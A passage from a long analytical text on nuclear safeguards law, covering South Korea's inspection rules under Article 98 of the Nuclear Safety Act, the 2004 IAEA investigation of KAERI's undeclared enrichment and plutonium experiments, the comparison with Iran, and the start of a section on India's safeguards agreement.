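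Paragraph 7 requires both Korean and foreign inspectors to produce a certificate of their authority. KINAC's internal rules are a little looser. According to *원자력검사원증의 의미와 법적 근거* (Hyeong, 2019), inspectors carry a card issued by the Commission and show it on request, and staff without a card may work under a colleague who has one. An owner who wanted to delay a visit could exploit this difference.

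Paragraph 5 lets the IAEA install monitoring equipment and fix seals, again under the supervision of the Commission's officials, so that it can monitor the movement of internationally controlled material. Inspectors from a supplier state do not have this power. In the translation, the seals are attached to the controlled material, and unlike Japan's law, paragraph 5 gives no clear basis for sealing other objects.

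South Korea accepted the Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the IAEA on 17 January 1962, according to the IAEA's *Korea, Republic of*. IAEA inspectors therefore have immunity there for their official acts.

### Which places paragraph 4 covers

South Korean law lets foreign inspectors enter premises whose occupant handles internationally controlled material or does the relevant research. The Additional Protocol defines access by location rather than by occupant, and some of the locations it covers may belong to people who do neither.

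| Place the IAEA may ask to visit | Protocol | Does paragraph 4 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A building on a working nuclear site | Article 5.a | Yes, if its occupier handles controlled material |
| A closed plant or laboratory that once held nuclear material | Article 5.a | Doubtful if the occupier no longer handles any |
| A laboratory doing declared fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Article 5.b | Probably, depending on the meaning of "relevant research" |
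| A workshop making centrifuge parts | Article 5.b | Only if the parts count as controlled material, or the workshop does relevant research |
| Any other location the IAEA specifies | Article 5.c | Not if the occupier has no such connection |

"Relevant research" could mean research on controlled material itself, or nuclear research more generally. Under the narrow reading, the paragraph would not cover a university group that models enrichment on computers and holds no uranium. The broad reading fits the rest of the Act better. Article 7 assigns KINAC safeguards work on nuclear material, nuclear technology, and research and development, and assigning it that work would make little sense if nobody could visit the researchers.

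Whether a workshop must admit inspectors depends largely on the Prime Minister's list of internationally controlled material. The Korean term for this material, 국제규제물자, uses a word for goods in general, so the list can include equipment. If centrifuge rotors are on the list, a company that makes them handles controlled material and must admit the inspectors.

Neither route helps with the company from the Japanese example, which machines tubes for aircraft makers and has no nuclear business. In Japan the owner would have to admit the IAEA, but in South Korea the owner could refuse without breaking Article 98. The Commission could not order the owner to report under paragraph 1 either, because that paragraph covers the same group of people. If the owner refuses, the government has to offer the IAEA something else, such as samples from a public road beside the workshop.

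### Whether the treaty fills the gap

Article 6 of the constitution gives the Additional Protocol the same effect as domestic law. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the IAEA's right of access already binds the workshop's owner. Paragraph 4 does not forbid visits to other premises, and a general 2011 statute should not override a more specific treaty of equal rank.

This is hard to accept because the Protocol places its duties on the state, and Article 5.c allows for cases in which the state is unable to provide access. A court could hardly read that wording as ordering the owner to admit inspectors.

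Even if a court found a right of entry in the treaty, which might make the owner's refusal unlawful, the treaty would not supply a penalty, and the court could not punish the owner under the Nuclear Safety Act. The Act's penalty provision covers refusal of an inspection "conducted under Article 98 (2) and (4)", and Korean courts may not extend a criminal offence by analogy.

The gap need not put South Korea in breach over an ordinary private building, because Article 5.c accepts other means. Closed nuclear facilities are a more serious problem, because Article 5.a contains no such exception. The practical risk there is probably small, since many old laboratories stand on the grounds of institutes that still handle nuclear material, and paragraph 4 covers those institutes. A site sold to a new owner after decommissioning would be the difficult case. The National Assembly could remove the doubt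 by adding words like Japan's "any other place", with a matching penalty.

### What refusal costs

Under Article 117, anyone who refuses, obstructs or evades an inspection under paragraph 2 or 4, or makes a false statement, faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million won, or both. Article 120 adds a fine for the employer, unless it took due care in supervising the employee. The fine is comparable to Japan's 1 million yen, but Japan's law has no prison term for turning away the IAEA.

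South Korea's offence of refusing or obstructing an inspection does not mention silence, so a prosecutor would have to argue that someone who will not answer is doing one or the other. Japan, by contrast, expressly punishes silence during routine IAEA inspections.

Seals have weaker protection. None of the Act's penalty provisions refers to paragraph 5, so blocking the installation of a camera or breaking an IAEA seal is not in itself an offence under the Act. Breaking a public official's seal is an offence under the general criminal code, but an IAEA inspector is not a Korean official, and it is unclear whether the rule would apply if a Commission official were present.

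South Korea punishes refusal more heavily under its statute on physical protection and radiation disasters. People who refuse or obstruct emergency-preparedness inspections face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, as Hyeong (2020) explains in *방사능방재법상의 검사와 관련된 벌칙에 관한 검토*. Operators who fail to undergo an inspection of their physical security face the same maximum, which is three times the maximum for refusing an IAEA inspection.

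Commission members and officials who disclose confidential nuclear information face a far heavier sentence of up to ten years in prison under Articles 108 and 115. Their duty of confidentiality covers only information "relating to nuclear energy", so it should reassure the owner of a reactor design more than the owner of an aircraft design.

Article 98, like Japan's law, does not authorise inspectors to force their way in. If they are kept out, they have to rely on the threat of prosecution, unless another law allows officials to enter, subject to the constitution's warrant rules.

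### The Commission, KINAC and the reforms after 2004

Until October 2004, the centre that ran South Korea's national safeguards work belonged to the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The safeguards staff therefore had the same employer as the scientists they were meant to oversee, including those whose undeclared nuclear experiments came to light that year. The government moved the centre out of the institute that October. The National Assembly amended the statute then in force in March and December 2005, according to the amendment history of the *Atomic Energy Act* (2010), and KINAC took over the centre's work in June 2006.

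KINAC is now its own legal entity, with a board of up to 11 directors and a separate auditor. It is independent of the research institute but not of the Commission, which approves the appointment of its directors, changes to its articles and its rules for entrusted work.

In 2011 the National Assembly split the old statute into the Nuclear Safety Act and the Nuclear Energy Promotion Act, and set up the Commission as a separate regulator. Until then, the science ministry had both promoted and regulated nuclear research. The Fukushima accident seems to have been the main reason for the reform, although separating promotion from regulation also addressed the problem exposed in 2004.

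The Commission now grants permits, issues orders and designates the officials who accompany foreign inspectors. KINAC carries out accounting inspections, manages information on internationally controlled material and handles import and export controls. A separate body, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), inspects reactors for safety.

Article 106 requires training that is meant to prevent undeclared work at an earlier stage. Operators and nuclear research institutions must send designated staff to training in "nuclear control", the Act's term for safeguards and trade controls, or face an administrative fine of up to 30 million won. Inspections alone cannot remove the risk that scientists do not realise a small experiment needs declaring. KINAC also runs training with the IAEA. The Korean Nuclear Society's *KINAC-IAEA Joint Workshop on IAEA Safeguards Activities and State's Obligations*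 (2026) lists a session in Jeju on 6 May 2026 about what operators must report under the safeguards agreement and the Protocol.

In June 2026 KINAC also briefed importers of nuclear items covered by South Korea's cooperation agreements (Koo, 2026, *KINAC holds briefing on nuclear-specific item import controls*). Such agreements can give a supplier state the right to send inspectors under paragraph 4, so importing the items may also mean accepting that state's inspectors.

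### The scale of inspection

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities worldwide in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). The standard safeguards text limits routine inspection to 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor, which would allow up to 1,300 inspector-days across South Korea's 26 reactors if each counts as a separate facility. The actual number should be well below this, because South Korea is one of the states for which the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, and the agency reduces routine inspection in those states.

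KINAC inspects independently of the IAEA, and its staff need to know how many items to check. With N items in a store, the usual approximation for the sample size is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here d is the number of items a diverter would have to tamper with, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. Suppose a store holds 200 fuel assemblies and a diverter would need 10. To keep the chance of missing all 10 at or below 10 per cent, inspectors must check 42. Lee (2026) describes software for KINAC that makes such calculations and tests whether material unaccounted for is statistically significant. One aim is to give KINAC its own figures for discussing safeguards conclusions with the IAEA.

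### Enrichment and submarines

At a summit in Gyeongju in October 2025, the United States agreed to support two South Korean ambitions: civil uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing, and a fleet of nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. Both would change what inspectors have to check.

The two countries' existing nuclear agreement restricts both plans. In *Institutional Challenges for Implementing Security Cooperation Under the 2025 ROK-U.S. Joint Statement*, KINAC researchers Jeong, Kho and colleagues (2026) explain that South Korea may enrich uranium under the agreement only to below 20 per cent, and only with written consent through a joint committee. Reprocessing also needs prior written agreement. The nuclear agreement bans any military use of what the United States supplies, so submarine fuel needs a separate agreement.

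The safeguards agreement allows a submarine reactor if South Korea first makes an arrangement with the IAEA under Article 14. The arrangement must state how long, or in what circumstances, safeguards will not apply, and South Korea must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material withdrawn from safeguards. According to Jeong and colleagues, the exemption begins only when the finished fuel goes into the reactor, so enrichment, transport and storage remain under safeguards. In September 2026 South Korea formally told the IAEA that it wanted to begin talks on an arrangement, as The Korea Herald reported in *IAEA says S. Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

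Article 98 would not need an amendment for this, because paragraph 4, which mentions ships, admits inspectors only within the scope of South Korea's international commitments. If an Article 14 arrangement takes the fuel in a submarine out of safeguards, the inspectors' right to go aboard and check it is reduced to the same extent. They would keep their access to a fuel store on shore.

The government also wants a separate statute for the submarines, and the Ministry of National Defense published a draft on 29 July 2026. The draft rules out nuclear weapons, commits the programme to cooperating with IAEA verification and sets up its own system of safety inspections, according to Naval News' *South Korea Issues Draft Law to Advance Jangbogo-N Nuclear Submarine Program* (2026). The Cabinet approved the bill on 29 September (Newspim, 2026). In November the National Assembly's reviewers called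 for more independent safety regulation and found it unclear which laws would apply to a test reactor on land, according to Edaily's *핵잠 특별법 국회 심의 첫 발* (2026). That uncertainty matters for inspectors because a reactor on land may hold fuel for years before any submarine sails.

Accounts conflict on where the fuel will come from. Davenport (2026), in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, interprets the government's plan of May 2026 as providing for domestic production. Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reports that by November Seoul was seeking fuel from the United States but had not secured it. Domestic production would bring far more inspection, because South Korea would need an enrichment plant, which the IAEA would have to safeguard.

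### The proposal for a basic law

In June 2026 Jun Bong-geun, a professor emeritus at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, proposed a statute to reassure other countries about these plans. He argues in *Why South Korea Needs a Basic Law on the Peaceful Use* (Jun, 2026) that the Nuclear Safety Act and the Nuclear Energy Promotion Act do not adequately set out the principles that should govern both, including peaceful use, non-proliferation and transparency. Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act is one of the models for the proposed statute.

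The argument for the law is that it would make South Korea's commitment not to build nuclear weapons more credible. North Korea's arsenal is growing and many South Koreans favour nuclear weapons, so other governments may suspect that a South Korean enrichment plant is also meant for weapons. President Lee Jae Myung has called nuclear armament "realistically impossible", but a later president could disagree. Jun argues that a statute is more binding than a politician's promise and can impose penalties on violators. The law would also bar civil enrichment plants from making submarine fuel.

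Jun acknowledges the objection that South Korea does not need the law because it already keeps its non-proliferation obligations. Jun replies that domestic law has not made these principles supreme. This is only partly convincing, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already has the effect of domestic law under the constitution, and a basic law would be an ordinary statute that a later National Assembly could amend. The basic law would improve on the treaty mainly by setting duties and penalties for particular people.

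A law confining South Korea's nuclear energy to peaceful uses would seem to forbid nuclear-powered submarines, even ones running on American fuel. The drafters would have to add an exception, which would weaken the reassurance the law is meant to give. The submarine bill avoids this problem by ruling out nuclear weapons rather than all military uses, but its commitments cover only the submarine programme.

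Jun's outline does not include a wider right of entry for inspectors. Extending paragraph 4 to any place the IAEA specifies would probably do more than a declaration of principle to convince other countries that South Korea has no undeclared enrichment work.

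## South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments and the 2004 investigation

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state laboratory in Daejeon, had enriched uranium in 2000 without reporting it. By November the list of unreported work also included a plutonium experiment, the production of 154 kilograms of uranium metal, and an attempt at chemical enrichment that began in 1979. The main account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*, which Director General Mohamed ElBaradei sent to the agency's Board of Governors on 11 November 2004 as GOV/2004/84.

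The safeguards agreement that South Korea accepted in 1975 did not forbid any of this work, but it required the government to report the nuclear material and describe the places where scientists used it. In 1991 the two Koreas signed a joint declaration that did rule out enrichment and reprocessing facilities, but the IAEA does not enforce it.

South Korea had pursued nuclear weapons before, so other governments took even small experiments seriously. According to Kerr's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, the weapons programme began in 1974 and ended under American pressure in late 1976. Seoul had sought a reprocessing plant from France and a heavy-water reactor from Canada. In 1978 the CIA noted that South Korean purchases of laser systems pointed to a "limited" isotope-separation programme, though the agency had no evidence of uranium experiments.

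### Separating uranium with lasers

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so most enrichment plants separate them using the slight difference in their weight. Laser methods instead use the very slight difference in the wavelengths of light they absorb.

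KAERI used atomic vapour laser isotope separation. The operators heat uranium metal in a vacuum chamber until it gives off vapour, then shine lasers through the vapour at wavelengths that only uranium-235 absorbs. The light knocks an electron off each uranium-235 atom it excites, leaving the atom positively charged. An electric field pulls the charged atoms onto collector plates, while most of the uranium-238 drifts past. A single pass can enrich uranium substantially, whereas centrifuges need many stages, so a small laboratory can enrich a tiny amount of uranium to a high level.

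The same equipment works on other metals. KAERI was developing it for elements such as ytterbium and gadolinium, which has an isotope that is useful in reactors because it absorbs neutrons. *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (Gorwitz, 2004) quotes Jeffrey Eerkens, a specialist in the field, as saying, "If they knew how to enrich ytterbium, then they could enrich uranium." Uranium requires a different laser frequency, but the technology is the same. An inspector therefore learns little about which metal was processed from looking at such a laboratory, and much more from dust in the chamber.

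### The experiments of 2000

South Korea declared three enrichment experiments, which it first dated to January and February 2000. After reviewing the information, the IAEA dated them to January, February and May. The scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and obtained about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 per cent uranium-235 and the peak was 77 per cent.

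The feed contained roughly 25 grams of uranium-235 and the product about 20 milligrams, so the scientists captured less than a thousandth of the uranium-235. The IAEA's working figure for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, more than a million times what they produced. The peak enrichment level of 77 per cent attracted more attention than the amount. Weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent, but 77 per cent could in theory work in a weapon, and it is far above the enrichment of the fuel in South Korea's power reactors.

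The IAEA checked these figures in two ways. Its first results from samples of the product showed an average enrichment of about 10 per cent, and a computer model of the equipment as South Korea described it gave results consistent with the declared levels. Both supported the claim that the experiments were small.

According to Cheon's *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, a study for a South Korean government institute, the science ministry described a single test in 2000 when it made the work public on 2 September. The IAEA counted at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000. The scientists first practised evaporating uranium, then measured which wavelengths it absorbs, and finally separated isotopes. Some of the earlier work used depleted uranium (the material left over from enrichment) that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. The experiments of 2000 used uranium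 metal that South Korea had made and never declared.

About 14 KAERI scientists took part. They enriched uranium roughly seven months after South Korea signed the Additional Protocol in June 1999, agreeing in principle to let inspectors look for this kind of work.

### Refused visits

On 10 December 2002 and again on 1 April 2003, the IAEA asked to visit KAERI's Laser Technology R&D Centre to confirm what work was done there. South Korea refused both times. It had not declared the centre as a nuclear facility, so routine inspectors had no right to enter, and the IAEA could ask for a visit only as a "transparency measure", which South Korea was free to refuse.

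A South Korean embassy official later told Kerr that Seoul had no obligation to allow such visits before it ratified the Protocol. That is probably right. The IAEA could have sought a special inspection, but an unexplained laser programme was a weak basis for one. The official's answer does not address South Korea's duty to report uranium, which had applied all along.

The Protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. In March, South Korea let IAEA inspectors into the centre but refused to let them take environmental samples. It said sampling had to wait until it had submitted its first declaration under Article 2.a, and it repeated that its laser enrichment research had used no nuclear material.

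The Protocol's articles on access set no such waiting period and allow sampling even at undeclared places. South Korea could answer that complementary access exists largely to check a declaration, and that South Korea had not yet made one. The IAEA recorded the refusal but did not list it among the breaches.

KAERI then had a few months to decide what to do. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) reports that the institute feared it could not keep the uranium work secret once inspectors started sampling, and that it confessed to the science ministry in late June. The first declaration was due on 17 August. Kang and colleagues say the ministry informed the IAEA that day, but the IAEA gives the date as 23 August.

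Inspectors were in the country by 30 August and came back in September and November. They took samples and photographs, made measurements, interviewed scientists and put seals on the main parts of the dismantled laser equipment. By then, KAERI had reused some of the other parts in its work on non-nuclear isotopes. ElBaradei praised South Korea's cooperation from this point on.

South Korea got less confidentiality than it expected in return. Cheon complains that part of the declaration leaked to an American newsletter, which forced the ministry's announcement of 2 September. Ten days later *The Washington Post* published the 77 per cent figure, which was already in the government's declaration. KAERI's president, Chang In-soon, had just told the newspaper that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average.

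### The uranium metal

To find out where the 3.5 kilograms of feed had come from, the inspectors visited a chemical plant in Ulsan, a research institute in Seoul, other KAERI buildings and a former coal mine at Goesan. During these visits, South Korea said that its scientists had made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s and that the laser team had used a little of it. The August declaration had left out some of this conversion work, and the IAEA reported that the omitted work came to light only through the agency's own checks.

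The uranium came from two sources. Ore from the Goesan mine had yielded about 25 kilograms. Imported phosphate rock, which often contains a little uranium, had yielded about 2,500 kilograms of one uranium compound and 100 kilograms of another at the Ulsan plant. South Korea said the uranium used in the laser experiments came from Ulsan.

Inspectors verified 133 kilograms of remaining metal. The enrichment experiments account for 3.5 of the other 21 kilograms. The IAEA's report doesn't break down the rest, and it gives no purpose for the metal. South Korea's power reactors burn uranium oxide, so the metal was not ordinary fuel. Producing it was the largest of the undeclared activities by quantity of material, but it got much less attention than the 200 milligrams of enriched uranium.

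### Two particles of plutonium

The plutonium case started seven years earlier, under the ordinary safeguards agreement. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles in samples from the hot cells of the TRIGA Mark III, a research reactor in Seoul. Hot cells are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. The particles were depleted uranium that had spent a short time in a reactor, with plutonium attached, and nothing South Korea had declared could explain them.

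The IAEA moved slowly because sampling in hot cells was then a fairly new technique and the agency did not fully trust the result. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the first in October 2003. The IAEA asked for an explanation that December, and South Korea admitted the experiment by letter on 31 March 2004.

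The experiment had begun in July 1981, when scientists put a small assembly of five fuel pins, containing about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, into the reactor. Over 82 days of irradiation, neutrons turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. In April and May 1982 the scientists dissolved the assembly and treated part of the solution with a solvent that draws out uranium and plutonium, the basic step in commercial reprocessing. They then tried to purify the plutonium.

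South Korea estimated that 0.7 grams of plutonium had formed in the fuel, and the IAEA agreed on the order of magnitude. South Korea said its scientists had extracted only a mixed solution containing an unknown amount of plutonium, which it expected to be under 40 milligrams. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a news report of December 2004, wrongly gives 0.7 grams as the amount separated.) The IAEA's working figure for the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is 8 kilograms. About 98 per cent of the plutonium was plutonium-239, the isotope that weapons designers want, as expected after such a short irradiation.

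South Korea had correctly reported moving the assembly to the reactor and irradiating it. Its inventory of 31 May 1982 then listed the assembly as still in the reactor core, although the scientists had already dissolved it. In September 1983 South Korea wrote it off as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated. According to Kerr, the science ministry later said that it had reported the experiment in 1983 but that the report contained an error. Calling this an error is generous. The IAEA's files held one South Korean report that the assembly had been irradiated and another that it had not, and a careful reader might have noticed the contradiction in 1983.

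The chemical enrichment test was the oldest and least successful of the experiments. Between 1979 and 1981, scientists passed a solution made from 700 grams of uranium oxide through a column of ion-exchange material, which holds back one isotope slightly more than the other. They wanted to know if the method could make reactor fuel with 3 per cent uranium-235, but they reached only 0.72 per cent, barely above the natural level. The IAEA found a reference to the work in open sources and asked about it, and South Korea supplied the details on 21 October 2004.

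### What the inspectors could no longer check

Much of the physical evidence was gone. In 1994, South Korea had dismantled all three laboratories capable of making uranium metal. It said two had produced the 154 kilograms and the third and largest had handled only depleted uranium. The records South Korea supplied matched this account, but the IAEA said it could not confirm the scale of production. It also could not confirm how much uranium South Korea had recovered from ore and phosphate, because the recovery plant no longer existed.

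One sample contradicted the official account that the material came from the Goesan mine. It was depleted uranium, which is a by-product of enrichment and could not have come straight from a mine. A mix-up of containers would explain the discrepancy, but so would several less innocent explanations. South Korea sent more information on 8 November, which the IAEA was still assessing when it reported to the Board three days later.

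South Korea said that no operating records of the plutonium experiment remained. An official told Kerr that the scientists had died or left the country. The separation equipment and the solution were still in storage at Daejeon, and the IAEA sealed both. The agency established from samples that the separation took place no later than 1982, and its preliminary view was that the scientists had done it only once at the Seoul site.

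### What the government knew

South Korea said throughout that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge, but the details of its account changed. In September 2004 the foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, told the United Nations about isolated research by a few scientists. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) summarises this as work that neither their supervisors nor the government knew of. By November South Korea was telling the IAEA that KAERI's president, and nobody higher, had authorised the laser experiments.

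A diplomat close to the IAEA told the Arms Control Association that more senior officials had probably known, given the number of government scientists, the cost of the equipment and the earlier attempts to mislead inspectors. Some observers also doubted the account of the plutonium work, because they thought nuclear specialists and American intelligence agencies had long known about it. Kang and colleagues mention the same rumours but think the ministry did not learn of the experiment until 2003.

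The government's claim that it did not know is at least possible. The national safeguards centre was still inside KAERI in 2000, so the ministry depended on the institute for information about its own work. Ignorance would not excuse the breach, because the agreement binds the state and KAERI is a state body, but it is relevant to whether the government intended it. According to SIPRI, the investigation found no evidence that South Korea was reviving its weapons programme.

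### The findings and the Board

GOV/2004/84 lists four failures. South Korea had not reported three sets of material: the material it used in the enrichment experiments; the uranium metal and the waste from making it; and the dissolved fuel assembly and the resulting plutonium solution. It had also not given the IAEA the required design information for the places where it did the work. ElBaradei called the failures "a matter of serious concern". He added that the quantities were not significant, that South Korea had corrected its reports, and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued.

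The report does not use the word "non-compliance", an important omission because of Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute. Under that article, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes their report to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and must report the case to the UN Security Council.

South Korea lobbied hard against a referral. Dawn reported that its vice foreign minister, Choi Young-jin, called the country's record "exemplary beyond any doubt" in a speech prepared for the Board. US officials were divided. According to the Belfer Center's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, State Department officials did not want an ally treated like Iran, while John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that a referral could show that Seoul was not seeking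 weapons. Some suspected that Bolton mainly wanted a precedent for referring Iran.

Wolfsthal (2004), in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, argued that referral would be in South Korea's own interest because it would demonstrate the country's openness and show North Korea how to resolve questions about a nuclear programme. North Korea was already using the affair as a reason to stay away from talks on its own weapons.

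On 26 November 2004 the Board settled for a statement by its chair, which the IAEA (2004) published. The statement repeated the phrase "serious concern", welcomed South Korea's cooperation and asked ElBaradei to report further "as appropriate". The Board did not pass a resolution, find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case. Delegates had told China Daily (2004) that such a statement could still carry an implicit threat of referral if the continuing investigation found something worse.

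The IAEA's public statement for 2004 counted South Korea, without naming it, among three states that had failed to report past activities. The other two were Iran and Libya. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved* reports that the agency first drew the broader conclusion for South Korea in June 2008, in its report on 2007. GOV/2004/84 remained the only written report to the Board on the case, so the public never learned how the agency accounted for the depleted uranium from Goesan.

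### The comparison with Iran

ElBaradei's reports on South Korea and Iran came out within days of each other in November 2004. The fullest case for a double standard is *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard*, which the journalist Gareth Porter published in Global Issues five years later. Both states had hidden conversion and enrichment work and misled inspectors about it. Iran had used 8 kilograms of natural uranium in the same kind of laser experiments for which South Korea had used 3.5, but South Korea had enriched uranium to 77 per cent, while Iran had never enriched it to a level needed only for weapons. Porter thinks the two states were treated differently for political reasons. In his account, Washington considered referring South Korea in order to set a precedent for Iran, and lost interest once Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment.

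In its report, the IAEA gave South Korea's answer about who had authorised the experiments and said it would investigate further, so Porter is wrong to write that the report gave no hint of any need to find out. The timing also weakens the comparison between South Korea and Iran, because the Board referred neither country to the Security Council in November 2004. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

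ElBaradei's statement to the Board that month contains the main points of a reply. Iran had followed a policy of concealment, giving misleading information and delaying access, and the IAEA records that this had created a "confidence deficit". Inspectors were still trying to trace the source of highly enriched uranium particles found in Iran and to learn how many centrifuges it had obtained through a secret supply network. South Korea had conducted a few laboratory experiments, all apparently over, and had given inspectors access in August.

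These differences justify a longer investigation of Iran, but they are a weaker reason for not calling South Korea's conduct non-compliance. Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time of the investigation, makes this argument in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He accepts that Iran's violations were much more severe and that nothing pointed to involvement by South Korea's military. But he has no doubt that South Korea's conduct was non-compliance, because the country had used undeclared material in sensitive work over many years and had at first taken steps that could look like concealment.

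Goldschmidt is also unpersuaded by the argument that the quantities were small. Iran had tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, and the Board had not treated that as trivial.

He proposes that the Board retroactively find South Korea in non-compliance and report the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Board had reported Libya this way in March 2004. Although Libya had admitted to a weapons programme, the report brought it no punishment, and Washington lifted some US sanctions the following month. South Korea would have suffered some embarrassment and probably little else. Because the Board avoided the word "non-compliance", Egypt got the same lenient treatment in 2005, and Iran could point to the inconsistency.

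ElBaradei drew the opposite lesson. When the American ambassador argued that South Korea's violations were not worth reporting to the Council, ElBaradei took this as proof that the IAEA was right to judge each case by its gravity. Goldschmidt concedes that the Board need not make a formal finding if the circumstances do not warrant one, so the Board acted within its powers. Goldschmidt's solution still seems better, because the Board would have used the same word for the same kind of breach and remained free to vary the consequences.

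South Korean scientists also resented a double standard. One analyst told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea*) that many of them wanted to experiment with enrichment and reprocessing but could not without American approval. Cheon points out that the United States let Japan do both. This may help explain why the scientists were tempted, though it does not excuse the secrecy.

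### How far the Protocol caused the disclosure

The Board's chair said that events in South Korea "demonstrate the utility of the Additional Protocol". Kang, Hayes and three colleagues went further and overstated the role of environmental sampling, writing that it had forced the disclosure of the enrichment work (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections*, 2004). The IAEA had taken no samples at the laser centre when South Korea confessed, because South Korea had refused to allow any. At most, the scientists feared what samples would show.

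The Protocol's contribution varied a good deal from one activity to the next.

| Activity | What led the IAEA to it | When South Korea acknowledged it | Part the Protocol played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | Interest in the laser programme from 2002 | August 2004 | Probably decisive |
| Uranium metal, 1980s | Tracing the feed for the lasers | By mid-September 2004 | Indirect, through the enrichment case |
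| Plutonium separation, 1982 | Particles in samples from 1997 and later | March 2004 | Small; it may have hastened the admission |
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | Open sources | October 2004 | Unclear |

The sequence of events is strong evidence that the Protocol prompted South Korea to disclose the laser work. South Korea twice refused the IAEA access when the agency could only request it, let inspectors in within weeks of the Protocol's entry into force, and disclosed the experiments when its first declaration came due. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' explanation that KAERI expected sampling to expose the work. But they wrote within days of the first reports and do not say how they knew what KAERI expected.

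The particles from Seoul may have made the threat of detection more believable. By the end of 2003 KAERI had reason to know that dust could expose an experiment two decades old, and its laser equipment had been in contact with uranium only four years earlier. If so, sampling that the IAEA did before the Protocol applied helped bring about the enrichment disclosure. Kang and colleagues say that KAERI allowed the Seoul sampling though it was not obliged to.

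The Protocol also put KAERI in a difficult position before any inspector arrived. South Korea had been telling the IAEA that its laser enrichment research had used no nuclear material, but Article 2.a.(i) required it to declare the research even if that was true. The ministry had to ask KAERI what to write. KAERI could tell the ministry the truth or help it sign a false declaration about a laboratory that the IAEA had been trying to enter since 2002 and would soon have the right to take samples from.

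## India's safeguards, facility by facility

India admits IAEA inspectors only to facilities it has offered for inspection and to places holding nuclear items that a foreign supplier sold on condition of safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and India first tested one in 1974. India would have to give up its weapons to join the treaty, so it has stayed out and has no duty to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

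### Safeguards as a condition of sale

India first admitted inspectors because foreign suppliers required IAEA safeguards. The United States required them for the two reactors it supplied at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and Canada for the first two in Rajasthan, which it helped build. K. L. Ramakumar, in *An Overview of Important Features of India's Safeguards Agreement (INFCIRC/754)*, writes that the IAEA has applied safeguards in India since 1969. He also lists agreements covering supplies from the Soviet Union (1978 and 1989) and France (1990). Ramakumar is a retired official of the Department of Atomic Energy, which runs India's nuclear programme, and says his views are personal.

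These agreements followed the items sold. India went on to build reactors of its own, and the IAEA had no right to enter them.

The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use but without IAEA inspection. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Suppliers tightened their export rules in response, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting states coordinate those rules, made comprehensive safeguards a general condition of sale. India was short of uranium but could not meet that condition while it kept its weapons.

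### The bargain of 2005

In a joint statement of 18 July 2005, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. The United States agreed to change its law and seek an exemption for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules.

In its 2006 separation plan, India offered to accept safeguards, in stages up to 2014, on 14 of the 22 power reactors then running or under construction. It also promised to put future civilian power reactors under safeguards, but kept the sole right to decide which reactors were civilian.

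The IAEA's Board approved the resulting safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, and the Suppliers Group granted India's exemption the next month. The agreement, INFCIRC/754, entered into force on 11 May 2009. Its preamble describes access to the international fuel market, including support for a strategic reserve of fuel, as an "essential basis" of India's consent to safeguards (IAEA, *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2009).

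### How a facility comes under the agreement

Paragraph 11 defines what the IAEA may check:

- facilities that India has listed in the Annex (11(a));
- foreign supplies that India's agreements with other states require it to put under safeguards (11(b));
- nuclear material that these facilities or supplies are used to produce or process (11(c));
- material or heavy water that India has substituted for safeguarded stock (11(d) and (e));
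- any other facility or location while it holds such items, "as notified by India" (11(f)).

Paragraph 12 confines the agreement to these items.

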